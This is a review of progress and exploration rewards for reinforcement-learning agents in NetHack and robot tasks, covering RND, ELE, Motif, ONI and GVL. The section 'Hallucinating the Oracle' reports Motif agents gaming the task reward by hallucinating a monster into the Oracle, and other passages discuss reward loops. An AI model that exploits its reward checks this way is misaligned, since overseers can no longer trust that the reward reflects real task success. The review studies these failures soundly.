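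| Valkyrie | 75% | 91% | 573 | 647 |
| Tourist | 50% | 57% | 11 | 219 |
| Wizard | 80% | 67% | 314 | 352 |

RND helped in most of these cases, but no agent using it found the Oracle in the Oracle task. One Valkyrie without RND found it once, by luck. Monks with RND reached an average depth of only 1.1 levels in that task. In the Scout task, monks reached level 5.5 with RND and 5.3 without it. They seem to have gone deeper there because of the small rewards for uncovering the map, with the novelty bonus adding little.

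When RND was the only reward, agents made no significant progress, even when they played the same dungeon every time.

Refinements of the idea had mixed results. *BeBold* (2020) reports that rewarding agents for crossing the boundary of what they have explored worked better than RND on all the NetHack tasks in its comparison. But *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) found that two other novelty bonuses, NovelD and E3B, were no better than RND. In its experiments, agents with RND never reached level 3 or 4 when the task rewarded them only for arriving there.

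### Too much novelty and no way back

Küttler and colleagues argue that novelty bonuses are probably insufficient in NetHack because the agent constantly reaches new states. Once an agent knows a room in *Montezuma's Revenge*, it must reach another room to see much that is new, but the first level of NetHack has a new layout in every game. If every state is new, the count-based bonus is 1 wherever the agent goes, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer the stairs to another corridor.

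With RND, the bonus can instead disappear too soon, because the second network also learns to predict the output for screens that merely resemble earlier ones. Küttler and colleagues report that the bonus often collapsed quickly, and they scaled down the second network's training loss by a factor of 100 to delay this. *RIDE* (2020) describes a similar early decline in randomly generated mazes. In either case, the bonus depends on how unfamiliar a screen looks, so a dead end can produce as large a bonus as the way down to the next level.

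Changing dungeons can't be the whole explanation, since RND alone also failed on a fixed dungeon. Another possible problem is how RND handles death. Burda and colleagues let the agent count novelty it would find after a game ends, reasoning that the penalty for dying is having to replay familiar parts. Küttler and colleagues kept this setting, but dying in NetHack leads to a new dungeon, so the penalty may be much smaller. They did not test whether the setting made their agents more reckless.

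Go-Explore has a more basic problem in NetHack because it depends on returning to earlier states, and Bruce and colleagues say that restoring arbitrary states is not feasible in the game. Researchers can replay one dungeon by fixing the random seed, but a route through that dungeon is useless in the next. Küttler and colleagues found that agents trained on few dungeons did well on those and poorly on new ones, and that the gap became small only with at least 1,000 training dungeons. It is also unclear how to group NetHack states into cells. Shrinking the image works for Atari, but it could erase important details from NetHack's map, where a single symbol can distinguish a harmless animal from a deadly one.

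### The 2021 competition

The NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge compared learned agents with handwritten programs and received 631 submissions. The organisers gave each agent a changing selection of heroes and ranked the agents by number of wins, then by median score. No agent came close to winning the game, so the median score decided the ranking.

Hand-written programs took the top three places overall. AutoAscend's median score of about 5,300 was nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural category, and its best single game scored about five times as much. That neural entry was itself a hybrid that used a trained network for fighting and hand-written rules for everything else. Piterbarg and colleagues report a more than fourfold gap in median score, perhaps because they compare AutoAscend with agents that learned everything.

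AutoAscend keeps a record of the levels it has visited and switches between strategies such as exploring, fighting and emergency healing. Hambro and colleagues think such strategies gave hand-written programs much of their advantage, since they are hard for a learning agent to discover from sparse rewards.

To test this, Piterbarg and colleagues recorded about 110,000 AutoAscend games, along with the strategy behind each action, and trained networks to imitate AutoAscend. Some networks predicted only the next key, while others first predicted the strategy and then chose a key to suit it. For a small recurrent network, predicting the strategy raised the average score from 658 to 931. Adding reinforcement learning raised it to 1,551, the best result for any of their networks, but AutoAscend averaged 8,556.

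A larger network that included a transformer, the architecture behind language models, scored 1,318 by imitation alone, and predicting the strategy lowered its score. Scores levelled off at around 1,000 as the number of training games approached 100,000. Each network trained for only 48 hours on one graphics processor, so these results are weak evidence about much larger models. In late 2024, *Syllabus* still described NetHack agents trained by reinforcement learning as behind both hand-written programs and agents trained by imitation.

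### A million and a half recorded games

AutoAscend still plays far below expert level, but there are recordings of much better games played by people. The public server nethack.alt.org has recorded its players' games since 2009. In *Dungeons and Data*, Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues (2022) turned these recordings into the human part of the NetHack Learning Dataset. That part contains 1.5 million games by 48,454 players, with almost 10 billion steps in total. A second part contains about 110,000 games played by AutoAscend.

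The human games range from quick deaths to wins, of which there are about 22,000. The median score is 836, well within the beginner range, while the mean is 127,218. Most of the steps still come from medium- to high-scoring games, because good players survive longer. AutoAscend would rank in the top 15% of these players by average score, although many of them played only a few games.

The recordings contain what appeared on the players' screens, but not the keys they pressed or a reward for each step. Ordinary imitation, called behavioural cloning, trains a policy π to make the expert's action more probable, by maximising

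Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

where oₜ is the observation at step t and aₜ is the action the expert took. Without aₜ, there is nothing to maximise. Reinforcement learning from recordings alone, known as offline reinforcement learning, normally needs the rewards as well. The AutoAscend games include keypresses and scores, so both methods work on them.

One way around this is to guess the missing keys. *Dungeons and Data* let an agent press keys at random and used its games to train a model to infer each key from the screens before and after it. A policy trained to imitate human games labeled by this model averaged 5.4 points, while one that imitated AutoAscend's recorded keys averaged 554. The two policies learned from different players, so the missing keys may not account for the whole gap. But an agent pressing random keys sees very little of what happens in an expert's game, so its experience is a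 poor basis for guessing the expert's keys.

Combining the guessed keys with reinforcement learning gave 884 points, hardly more than the 868 from reinforcement learning alone, though training was more stable. With AutoAscend's real keys, the combination reached 1,282.

The human recordings preserve the order of screens, so Bruce and colleagues could still train their progress function on temporal distances. They used games by ten of the server's best players.

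## Learning progress from recordings of expert players, 2023

Bruce and colleagues call their method Explore Like Experts (ELE). They first train a progress function on recorded games to estimate how far apart in time two screens are. Then they freeze the function and use its estimates as a progress reward while an agent plays new games.

### From two screens to a reward

The progress function f takes two screens from the same game, sᵢ and sⱼ, and learns to predict this progress label:

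y = sgn(j − i) × log(1 + |j − i|)

Here i and j are the steps at which the screens appeared, and sgn is +1 if the second screen came later and −1 if it came earlier. If the second screen came 8 steps later, the label is the natural logarithm of 9, or 2.20, and if it came 250 steps later, the label is 5.53. Swapping the screens reverses the sign, so 2.20 becomes −2.20. Training minimises the squared difference between f and y.

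The two screens can be up to 10,000 steps apart, and without the logarithm the longest gaps would dominate the training. Mistaking 1,000 steps for 2,000 would give a squared error of 1,000,000, while mistaking 8 for 16 would give only 64. With the logarithm, the squared errors are 0.48 and 0.40. The pairs are also sampled so that short gaps are well represented. Mazoure, Bruce and colleagues (2023) describe the sampling as log-uniform in their follow-up to ELE, *Accelerating exploration and representation learning with offline pre-training*, which means that gaps of 1 to 10 steps come up about as often as gaps of 1,000 to 10,000.

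To use the estimate as a reward, Bruce and colleagues convert it back into steps. The exact inverse of the label is

f̂ = sgn(f) × (e^|f| − 1)

The paper prints +1 where this formula has −1, which is probably a misprint, since the paper describes the formula as a return to the linear scale. With +1, every forward estimate would be two steps too long, and an estimate close to zero would jump between −2 and +2.

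The agent's total reward at step t is then

rₜ + w f̂(sₜ₋ₖ, sₜ)

where rₜ is the task's own reward, the weight w is 0.01 and the history length k is 8.

In the agent's own game the two screens are always eight steps apart, but f receives only the screens, so its estimate depends on what has changed between them. A function that measured time perfectly would return 8 at every step and be useless as a reward. If the agent has just gone down a staircase, f might return 5.0, because experts usually spend a while on each level. That converts to about 147 steps and a reward of 1.47. If the agent has uncovered a few squares of corridor, f might return 1.6, which converts to about 4 steps and a reward of 0.04. (These outputs are invented.) If the agent has paced around a room it already knew, the reward is close to zero, because the experts' games contain similar pairs of screens in both orders and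 the positive and negative labels cancel.

The reward therefore measures how many steps of expert play would match the agent's progress over its last eight steps. Because the comparison spans eight steps, one descent counts toward eight consecutive rewards, for a total of about 12 in this example.

As with other rewards based on pairs of screens, the progress estimates don't have to add up to zero around a loop, so an agent could keep collecting reward by repeating one. The sizes of the rewards give some protection against this. In the sparse tasks, the reward for success is 1,000 and the discount factor is 0.997, so a reward of r at every step forever is worth r/0.003. For an agent one step from success, a loop would have to give a reward of 3 per step to match this, which means an estimated 300 steps of progress at every step. For an agent at the start of a game that takes 547 steps to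 finish, the loop would need about 58 estimated steps of progress at every step. However, this only protects an agent that has already learned where the big reward is.

### A direction in the noise

Bruce and colleagues illustrate the method on a grid of 200 by 200 cells. The agent starts in the middle of the left edge, can move in eight directions, and receives a reward of 1,000 for reaching the middle of the right edge. The demonstrators take the best move only 2.5% of the time and otherwise move at random.

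Random moves cancel out on average, so a demonstrator drifts towards the goal by 0.025 cells per step. Over n steps the drift grows in proportion to n, but the random spread grows only with the square root of n. The horizontal position has a variance of about 0.76 per step, which gives the following figures if we ignore the edges of the grid:

| Steps | Average drift towards the goal (cells) | Random spread (standard deviation, cells) | Chance of ending up closer | Chance of ending up further away |
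|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.87 | 39% | 37% |
| 8 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 45% | 39% |
| 1,200 | 30 | 30 | 84% | 16% |
| 8,000 | 200 | 78 | 99.5% | 0.5% |

Over eight steps, the spread is about twelve times the drift, so it is hard to tell where a demonstrator is heading. Over 8,000 steps, the drift is more than twice the spread.

A program that copied the demonstrators' moves exactly would wander as much as they do. A program that always took their most common move in each cell would need a lot of data to do better. Even in the middle row, where stepping right is always best, the demonstrators step directly right about 14.7% of the time and directly left about 12.2%. Separating those two rates by two standard errors would take about 1,700 visits to a cell, and the grid has 40,000 cells.

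ELE can use pairs of cells that are far apart. Suppose the demonstrator follows a random walk with drift μ and variance σ² per step. For two cells a horizontal distance d apart, the right-hand cell comes later e^(2μd/σ²) times as often as the left-hand cell does. The right-hand cell comes later in only 52% of pairs of neighbouring cells, compared with 63% of pairs at a distance of 8 and 96% at a distance of 50.

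This also explains how a function trained on long gaps can guide an agent over eight steps. An agent that heads straight for the goal covers eight columns in eight steps, but the demonstrators hardly ever did so and would need 320 steps at their average drift. In their recordings, two cells eight columns apart are usually many steps apart, and the right-hand cell came later more often than not. The agent therefore gets a positive reward for going right and a negative one for going left.

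The demonstrators averaged about 950 points, so they reached the goal in roughly 95% of their attempts. A Q-learning agent without the progress reward averaged around 700 by the end of 20,000 attempts and took long detours. With the progress reward, the agent came close to 1,000 and soon found nearly the shortest path.

An appendix models the same idea as a random walk along a line. Simulated walkers had 2,000 steps to reach a target 200 units away, and the largest share finished near it when their drift was 0.1 per step, the distance divided by the time. This suggests that demonstrators can be very noisy but need some drift in a useful direction. The demonstrators in the grid had exactly the same goal as the agent, while NetHack experts are trying to win the whole game, a goal that only partly overlaps with the tasks in the experiments.

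### Choosing the players

The archive at nethack.alt.org had grown to about seven million sessions, including games by beginners and by scripts that barely play. Hambro and colleagues point out that people also play for different reasons, such as fun or discovery. Bruce and colleagues expected so much bad play to harm any method that learned from it.

They kept only the ten players with the highest Z-scores. NetHack players devised this ranking as an alternative to the game's own score. A player's first win with a particular role, such as wizard, is worth 1 point, the second with that role 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. In the example from NetHackWiki's *Z-score*, a player with four wins as a wizard and one as a priest gets 1 + 0.50 + 0.33 + 0.25 + 1 = 3.08. Five wins with five different roles would be worth 5.

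The researchers also dropped sessions with unusual screen settings and those shorter than 100 steps. They excluded the short sessions to reduce the number of games in which players reloaded a saved position after something went wrong. That left 16,478 sessions with about 184 million steps. According to Google DeepMind's *NAO Top 10 Dataset*, the public release of these recordings, a session runs from login to logout, so a long game can span several sessions.

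ELE learned mostly from five of the ten players, who supplied more than 99% of the data by file size. The two highest-ranked players accounted for 61% of the steps.

### Seven tasks

The experiments used the Score, Scout and Oracle tasks and added four sparse ones. In Depth 2 and Depth 4, the agent has to reach dungeon level 2 or 4. In Experience 2 and Experience 4, it has to kill enough monsters to raise the hero to experience level 2 or 4. Like Oracle, each of the four new tasks gives a single reward of 1,000 and then ends.

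The agent could use all 121 actions and had to handle every menu and message. It played a randomly chosen role in each game, which is hard even for people, who tend to have favourite roles. Each method trained for a billion steps, with five runs per task. The underlying agent was Muesli, a simplified relative of DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero that does not search deeply through possible futures.

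Bruce and colleagues compared ELE with Muesli alone and with four other additions to it, tuning the settings of each. RND, the novelty bonus, used no recordings. The other three learned from the same ten players:

- BCO guesses the experts' missing keys and trains the agent to imitate them, as Hambro and colleagues did. Here it learned to guess from the agent's own games instead of from random play.
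- GAIfO trains a classifier to distinguish the experts' transitions from the agent's. The agent receives a reward when the classifier mistakes its transitions for an expert's.
- FORM trains one network to predict the experts' next screen and another to predict the agent's. The reward is log p_expert(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ) − log p_agent(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ), which is positive when a transition is more typical of the experts than of the agent.

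All the methods also received the task's own reward. The table shows the results and the average length of ELE's games, which roughly indicates how far away the reward was.

| Task | Average length with ELE (steps) | Result after a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Scout | 596 | ELE similar to the other methods |
| Score | 512 | ELE similar to the other methods |
| Depth 2 | 76 | ELE and FORM both did well |
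| Experience 2 | 133 | Only ELE earned any reward |
| Depth 4 | 184 | Only ELE earned any reward |
| Experience 4 | 387 | Only ELE earned any reward |
| Oracle | 547 | Only ELE earned any reward |

The progress reward helped a lot when the task's own reward was too rare for the agent to find, but added little when that reward was frequent.

In a statistical test comparing randomly sampled runs of two methods at a time across the tasks, ELE beat FORM about 70% of the time and each of the other methods at least 85% of the time. The 70% is lower than one might expect from the table. If ELE had won every comparison on the four tasks where FORM earned nothing, and half of those on the other three, the figure would be about 79%. So either some ELE runs also failed on the hard tasks, or FORM was often ahead on the easier ones. With only five runs per task, the 70% is a rough estimate.

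To show how hard the Oracle task is, Bruce and colleagues had an intermediate-level human player attempt it 170 times. The player found the Oracle in 48.2% of games. The games lasted 864 steps on average, or about eight minutes, and the longest took 35 minutes. ELE's games were shorter, at 547 steps, partly because the agent took more risks.

Bruce and colleagues think FORM fell behind ELE on the hardest tasks because it has to predict the next screen in detail. It cannot predict what is behind a closed door or what the next randomly generated level looks like. The experts also have different styles, so even their predictable moves vary. ELE's progress function only has to detect that the hero is further into the game. It also learns from pairs of screens up to 10,000 steps apart, while FORM learns only from consecutive screens. FORM's blurry predictions of unexplored rooms fit this explanation,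 but Bruce and colleagues did not isolate the cause in a separate experiment.

### Which choices mattered

The progress function is not very accurate. Only about 55% of its estimates fall within 50% of the true temporal distance. Experts can take many routes between two distant screens, so a precise answer often doesn't exist. The estimates can still serve as a reward if they are higher on average for useful actions than for useless ones.

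The inaccuracy matters more when the agent's current screen is compared with the start of the game. Bruce and colleagues tried three versions of the reward on Depth 4 and Oracle:

- progress over the last eight steps, f̂(sₜ₋₈, sₜ), which worked best;
- the latest step's contribution to that progress, f̂(sₜ₋₈, sₜ) − f̂(sₜ₋₈, sₜ₋₁), which worked reasonably well;
- progress since the start, f̂(s₀, sₜ), which worked poorly.

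They blame the poor result on noise in the long-range estimates. Another reason may be that the agent is rewarded for its total progress since the start rather than for new progress, so it can keep collecting reward by waiting. At the same weight of 0.01, an agent whose estimated progress is 500 steps would receive 5 per step. If this continued indefinitely, the discounted total would be about 1,670, more than the 1,000 for finding the Oracle.

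Other history lengths also worked on the Oracle task, though eight steps did best.

The effect of the number of players varied by task. Bruce and colleagues trained progress functions on the top 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 players. Large groups did well on the Score task, but the top ten gave the best results on Oracle, even though the top 100 had three times as much data. The functions were about equally accurate, so this cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the top ten's recordings happen to contain the largest share of low dungeon and experience levels, where all seven tasks take place. They looked for this explanation after seeing the results. They also chose the group that suited ELE best and gave the same recordings to the competing methods, which might have done better with another group.

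Bruce and colleagues hid NetHack's optional turn counter, which shows the number of turns played, from every method. With the counter visible, the progress function relied almost entirely on subtracting one turn count from the other. Its training error was much lower than without the counter, but it gave a worse reward. Agents trained on it explored badly because almost anything they did, including random moves, made the counter advance.

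With the clock hidden, they measured which characters on the screen most affected the estimate. The estimate responded to newly revealed parts of the map, the dungeon and experience levels, the hero's abilities, gold, magic power and armour. It also responded to the game's score, which tends to rise with real progress in the expert games the function learned from.

### Where elapsed time is the wrong measure

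Hiding the clock was easy in NetHack because it always appears in the same place. In other environments, subtler clues, such as a moving shadow or a battery running down, may show how much time has passed, and removing them all may be difficult. Bruce and colleagues suggest looking for an automatic way to filter out such clues, but do not develop one.

The paper identifies two kinds of task that the method does not suit. In a cyclic task, the same situations recur, so a later screen is not a sign of more progress. In a maintenance task, such as balancing a pole, success means that nothing changes. An expert's first and thousandth screens look alike, so the progress function has nothing to learn from. A visible clock might help here, because the goal is to keep the pole upright for longer.

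Tasks that do end can contain smaller cycles. *TimeRewarder* gives the example of a robot hand that reaches for a drawer, puts something inside and pulls back. The hand passes through the same position twice, once with four steps left and once with one. A function that takes a single image as input can only learn the average, 2.5, which is wrong both times. *TimeRewarder* proposes giving the function several recent images, which would show whether the hand was moving toward the drawer or away from it.

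The agents' recklessness is a different kind of problem. Over the first 500 steps, their estimated progress rose faster than that of the experts or the intermediate player. Bruce and colleagues also observed that people played much more carefully. This is unsurprising given the reward. Someone who wants to win has to keep the hero alive for tens of thousands of steps, but with a discount factor of 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only 5% of its value. The sparse tasks also end as soon as the agent arrives, so a hero who reaches the Oracle starving and nearly dead earns the same reward as a healthy one.

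The progress function learned how quickly careful players advance, but rewarding progress does not encourage the agent to play as carefully. Playing less carefully worked for short tasks near the top of the dungeon, but it would probably hurt an agent later in a full game. ELE did not come close to winning NetHack.

### Using the recordings twice

ELE condenses 184 million steps into a function that outputs a single number. Mazoure and colleagues suspected that this discards useful information, so they also used the same recordings to teach the agent how to read the screen.

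They trained a network to turn each screen into an embedding. Given one screen, the network had to pick out another from slightly later in the same session, among unrelated screens from other moments and other games. Its loss was

−log(e^g(s, s⁺) / Σ e^g(s, s′))

where g scores how well two screens match, s⁺ is the true later screen, and the sum runs over s⁺ and the unrelated ones. The later screen was about 20 steps ahead on average. The agent then received the embedding instead of the raw screen. The embedding network stayed fixed, while the layers that gave the agent its memory and chose its actions were trained on top.

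Mazoure and colleagues used the same seven tasks and five runs per method, but trained for far fewer steps, 200 million per task and 500 million for Oracle. ELE still beat plain Muesli on the sparse tasks but did worse on Score and Scout. They suggest that ELE's main drawback is reducing the recordings to one number. That could explain why the recordings helped so little, but not why ELE fell behind an agent that used no recordings. The progress reward may have drawn the agent away from what earns reward in those two tasks. Any such harm may fade with longer training, since ELE was level with the other methods after a billion steps.

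Pre-training greatly improved both Muesli and ELE on Score and Scout. On the five sparse tasks, pre-training alone was not enough because the agent still rarely found the reward, but adding pre-training to ELE made the agent learn faster on all five. The progress reward seems to help the agent find the sparse reward, and the embedding then helps it learn from what it finds.

When the agent's embedding reused layers from the progress function, which had already been trained on expert games, the agent started faster but ended up worse than ELE with no pre-training. Evidently, an agent needs more than features that are good for estimating temporal distance to choose actions. Allowing the embedding to keep changing during play made little difference on most tasks.

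### The human work behind free labels

ELE's labels require nothing beyond the recordings, and they are plentiful. A session averages about 11,000 steps, so it contains tens of millions of possible pairs of steps.

The human effort behind the dataset went into playing the games. The intermediate player in the Oracle experiment averaged 1.9 steps per second. At that speed, the dataset's 184 million steps would take about 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work. Experts may play faster or slower, but this would still be too much skilled play to commission for one experiment. It was available because people enjoy NetHack and the server's hosts had recorded their games for 14 years.

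Bruce and colleagues also had to decide which players to trust. They could use a ranking the players had already worked out and test different cut-offs against the task they cared about. They knew the game well enough to realise that the turn counter would spoil the labels. In a field with no agreed ranking, choosing good demonstrators could take as much expertise as labelling their steps.

Narrower tasks need far fewer recordings. *TimeRewarder* used 100 script-generated videos for each of ten simulated robot-arm tasks. Its function also predicts temporal distance in both directions, and its reward compares consecutive images, with a bonus for success. The robot learned nine of the ten tasks almost perfectly in 200,000 steps, and on nine it did better than with the benchmark's hand-written reward. The method could also learn from videos of people. On three tasks, the researchers used 20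 videos of human demonstrations and only one of the robot. But each of these tasks has a fixed goal and a short route to it, so a few examples can cover most of what the robot will encounter, whereas NetHack generates a new dungeon for every game.

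## Language models as judges of progress in games, 2023 to 2026

ELE learned what progress looks like from recordings of expert players, which few tasks have. Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing, including advice about NetHack and common-sense facts, such as that keys open doors. Motif, a system by Klissarov and colleagues, turned a language model's judgments into a reward without using any recordings of human play.

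### Comparing messages

NetHack shows a short text message, such as "The door opens", on about 10% to 20% of screens. To collect messages, Klissarov and colleagues trained an ordinary agent to maximise the game's score in ten runs of a billion steps each, saving 100 games after every 100 million steps. They then gave pairs of messages to Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and asked which message was the better sign of progress. The model wrote a summary of NetHack, discussed the two messages, and chose the first, the second or neither. Its input did not include the map or the agent's actions.

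A language model is too slow to judge every screen during training, so a small network learns to imitate its preferences. The network gives each message m a score r(m), and the probability that it assigns to message a being better than message b is

P(a ≻ b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

The loss for each pair depends on the language model's answer:

- if it preferred a, the loss is −log P(a ≻ b);
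- if it preferred b, the loss is −log P(b ≻ a);
- if it had no preference, the loss is the average of those two.

If the network scores "The door opens" at 2 and another message at 0, it gives the first message an 88% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.13 if the language model preferred the first message, 2.13 if it preferred the other, and 1.13 if it had no preference. In the last case, training pulls the two scores together.

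Only the differences between scores affect this loss, so adding 10 to every score would fit the preferences equally well. But an agent that received an extra 10 for every message would have a strong reason to make messages appear, whatever they said. Motif therefore ignores scores below a threshold ε and reduces the reward for repeated messages:

reward = r(m) / N(m)^β if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

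Here N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game, and β controls how quickly the reward shrinks.

This reward depends on a single event, while a progress reward depends on a change between two states. Closing a door doesn't cancel the reward for opening it, so without the division by N(m) an agent could earn reward forever by opening and closing the same door. If β is 1, opening the door a hundred times earns about 5.2 times as much as opening it once. If β is 2, the total never exceeds 1.65 times the first reward.

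### What Motif achieved

On the Score task, agents trained only on Motif's reward scored higher than agents trained only on the score, and agents trained on both scored highest. The score-only agents hurried down the dungeon before they were strong enough, while the Motif-only agents lived longer and killed more monsters.

Klissarov and colleagues also tested Motif on tasks that gave a single reward of 50 for reaching a certain place. Motif made significant progress towards dungeon levels 3 and 4. Agents with only the task's reward never reached those levels, and neither did agents with the novelty bonus RND. For level 2, which is much easier to reach, Motif learned faster than RND but had a lower final success rate. On the Oracle task, Motif succeeded in about 30% of games. Previously, only methods that learned from human demonstrations had made any progress on it.

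The reward depended on the judge and its instructions. On the level 3 task, success rose as the Llama 2 judge grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. The usual prompt included hints about good play, such as killing monsters and going down. Without the hints, Motif still did well on the Score task, though clearly worse than with them. Adding a sentence in favour of combat to the hint-free prompt increased kills by 150%, and adding one in favour of gold increased the gold collected by 106%. A sentence in favour of going down the dungeon increased descents by only 17%.

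### Hallucinating the Oracle

Klissarov and colleagues found that the agents that had succeeded at the Oracle task almost never left the first level, which is at least four levels above the real Oracle.

The agents learned to get the reward for reaching the Oracle by hallucinating that another monster was the Oracle. They stayed alive for thousands of steps until they met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed it and ate the corpse. A hallucinating hero sees monsters as other characters from the game. The agents then approached a monster and did not attack it, even if it attacked first. If they survived and the drug lasted long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle, and the environment detected an Oracle next to the hero and gave the reward.

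The fault was in the task's reward, which depended on how a nearby character appeared to the hero. Any agent that hallucinated at the right moment would have received it. Potential-based shaping would not have prevented this, because it does not change which policy is best under the task's reward, even if that policy is to hallucinate.

Motif's learned reward contributed to the problem, because agents trained on the task's reward alone never discovered the trick. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each produce sensible behaviour alone can produce bad behaviour together. However, the task's reward produced sensible behaviour on its own only because the agents were too weak to exploit it. When the researchers changed the check to exclude hallucinating heroes, Motif succeeded less often but still did well, so its learned reward also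 helped with the real task.

The prompt's wording also affected which solution the agents found. With a reworded prompt that meant almost the same thing, the agents went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. This would have been hard to predict from reading the two prompts. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the hallucination trick in a collection of 26 surprising behaviours of AI systems.

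ELE's agents probably did not cheat in this way, because the hallucination trick took thousands of steps and their games on the Oracle task lasted 547 steps on average.

### Learning the reward during play

Motif needs a varied set of messages before training starts, and Klissarov and colleagues got theirs from an agent trained on the game's score. Tasks with only a sparse reward have no such score. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for messages collected in advance with ONI, a system that learns the reward while the agent plays.

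The agent's new messages go into a queue, and a language model on a separate machine labels the latest ones first. The agent doesn't wait for the answers. A training run of two billion steps took 19 to 20 hours, during which a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, labelled about 810,000 messages. That is one message for roughly every 2,500 steps. Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of turning the labels into a reward:

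| Variant | Question for the language model | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Is this message helpful? | The stored label, 1 or 0, and 0 for a message without a label |
| Classification | Is this message helpful? | 1 if a network trained on the labels puts the chance of "helpful" above 50%, otherwise 0 |
| Ranking | Which of these two messages is better? | A score fitted to the preferences, as in Motif |

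Classification matched Motif on the Score task and on reaching levels 3 and 4, but did somewhat worse on the Oracle task. Zheng and colleagues kept that task even though they knew agents could cheat on it, so the gap doesn't show which agents were better at finding the real Oracle. Retrieval came close to classification on every task.

Ranking did no better than classification, even though it can value a rare treasure above a few gold coins, which yes-or-no labels cannot do. Zheng and colleagues suggest that agents see too few different messages early in the game for this to matter. Without any task reward, classification beat Motif on three of the four measures, which were experience level, dungeon level, gold and the amount of map explored.

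Running the system's language model on four graphics processors instead of one produced many more labels but no clear improvement. When the researchers kept only one label in a hundred, retrieval failed badly, but classification did about as well as before because its network could generalise to unlabelled messages. When Zheng and colleagues ran Motif with newer Llama models, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter model on the Score and Oracle tasks, so model size mattered less than in Klissarov and colleagues' experiments.

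They also tested a much simpler reward, based on how similar the words in a message are to those in a written goal. It needs no language model during training, yet it closely tracked or matched both Motif and ONI. It failed completely without a term that reduces the reward for repeated messages. On these tasks, a rough idea of which messages are good may be enough if the agent cannot keep earning reward from the same message.

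The language model helped when the goal was harder to express as a list of words. Zheng and colleagues told one agent to collect gold without killing monsters and another to kill monsters without collecting gold. The two goals use nearly the same words, so agents trained on word similarity behaved almost identically. With ONI, one agent concentrated on gold and the other on fighting.

### Reading progress from shuffled video

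In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) used a model that reads both images and text to estimate progress from robot video, which has no text messages like NetHack's. Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), gives the model a description of the task and 30 frames from one attempt. The model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in the main experiments, then estimates how much of the task is complete in each frame, from 0 to 100%.

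When the model sees the frames in order, it tends to give steadily rising progress percentages whether the robot is succeeding, stuck or making things worse. It can produce a plausible answer from a frame's place in the sequence without examining the picture. Ma and colleagues shuffle the frames to prevent this, and Bruce and colleagues hid NetHack's turn counter for the same reason.

They leave the first frame in place and tell the model that it shows the start. Without this, the model often couldn't tell which way time was running, since a video of a robot opening a drawer looks just as plausible backwards. *ROVER* (2025), a later paper on robot video, reproduces the prompt, which says that the robot may not be skilled and asks for negative percentages when a frame shows less progress than the start. The model also sees its earlier answers as it works through the frames, which helps keep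 its answers consistent.

To measure accuracy, Ma and colleagues sort the frames by estimated progress and compare the result with the true order. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. On demonstrations from the RT-1 robot dataset, the average correlation was 0.74. It was −0.08 when the model rated each frame without access to the others.

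Results were much weaker on harder tasks. On 250 household tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress, the median correlation was 0.12. Adding one example of the same task, with its frames shuffled and labelled, raised it to 0.37. Videos of people doing the task also helped.

Shuffling matters most for failed attempts. When the frames are in order, the percentages rise in both successes and failures, so both get similarly high correlations. Shuffling the frames spreads the correlations for failures across the whole range. Ma and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as successful if its correlation was at least 0.5. On six simulated tasks, where the robot succeeded about half the time, this classified 71% of attempts correctly, or 75% with one example. Asking the model directly whether the robot had succeeded gave the correct answer 62% of the time.

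Some of the correlations are hard to interpret. The average for RoboNet, a dataset in which robots often moved at random, was −0.85, which means that the model consistently put the frames in nearly the reverse order. Ma and colleagues attribute low correlations in such data to the lack of a clear order, but frames with no recognisable order should give an average close to zero.

For training, Ma and colleagues used the gain in estimated progress to decide which parts of human demonstrations a robot should imitate most closely. The action taken between frames k and k + 1 gets the weight

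exp(τ × (vₖ₊₁ − vₖ))

where v is the estimated progress and τ sets how strongly the gain counts. With τ = 5, for example, an action that raises progress by 0.2 gets a weight of 2.7, while one that changes nothing gets 1.

The weighting was compared with ordinary imitation on seven real tasks, with ten attempts each. It improved four tasks, made no difference to one and harmed two. The average success rate rose from 54% to 57%, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few attempts. The two tasks that got worse had the lowest correlations, 0.09 and 0.19, because the overhead camera didn't show progress clearly. Researchers could therefore check the correlation on a few demonstrations to see whether they should avoid using the estimates for a particular task.

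Like ELE's labels, the correlation uses time as the ground truth, and Ma and colleagues note that it doesn't work well for repetitive tasks such as stirring or wiping.

### Having a language model write the progress function

A language model can also write a program that calculates progress, so that training can run without further calls to the model. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to do this for simulated robot arms. The prompt describes the task and lists the available measurements, such as the positions of the hand and the object.

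GPT-4o first divides the task into subtasks. For a pick-and-place task, these are "move to object", "grasp object", "move to goal" and "release object". It then writes code that identifies the robot's current subtask and measures how much of it is done. Progress is the number of completed subtasks plus the completed fraction of the current one, so a robot that has grasped the object and carried it halfway to the goal has a progress of 2.5. Ng and colleagues' potential for collecting numbered flags worked in much the same way, but a person had to write it.

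The reward uses potential-based shaping, with the progress function as the potential, and adds a bonus for success. The policy also receives a numerical encoding of the current subtask's name.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 15 tasks with five training runs each. In nearly every task, it did better than the two other methods based on language models, one that had a language model write the whole reward function and one that rewarded the agent for finishing subtasks. On two of the hardest tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, the new method succeeded almost every time, while the methods it was compared with succeeded less than 15% of the time. In a separate test, replacing the progress reward with one that human experts had written for the environment made performance significantly worse.

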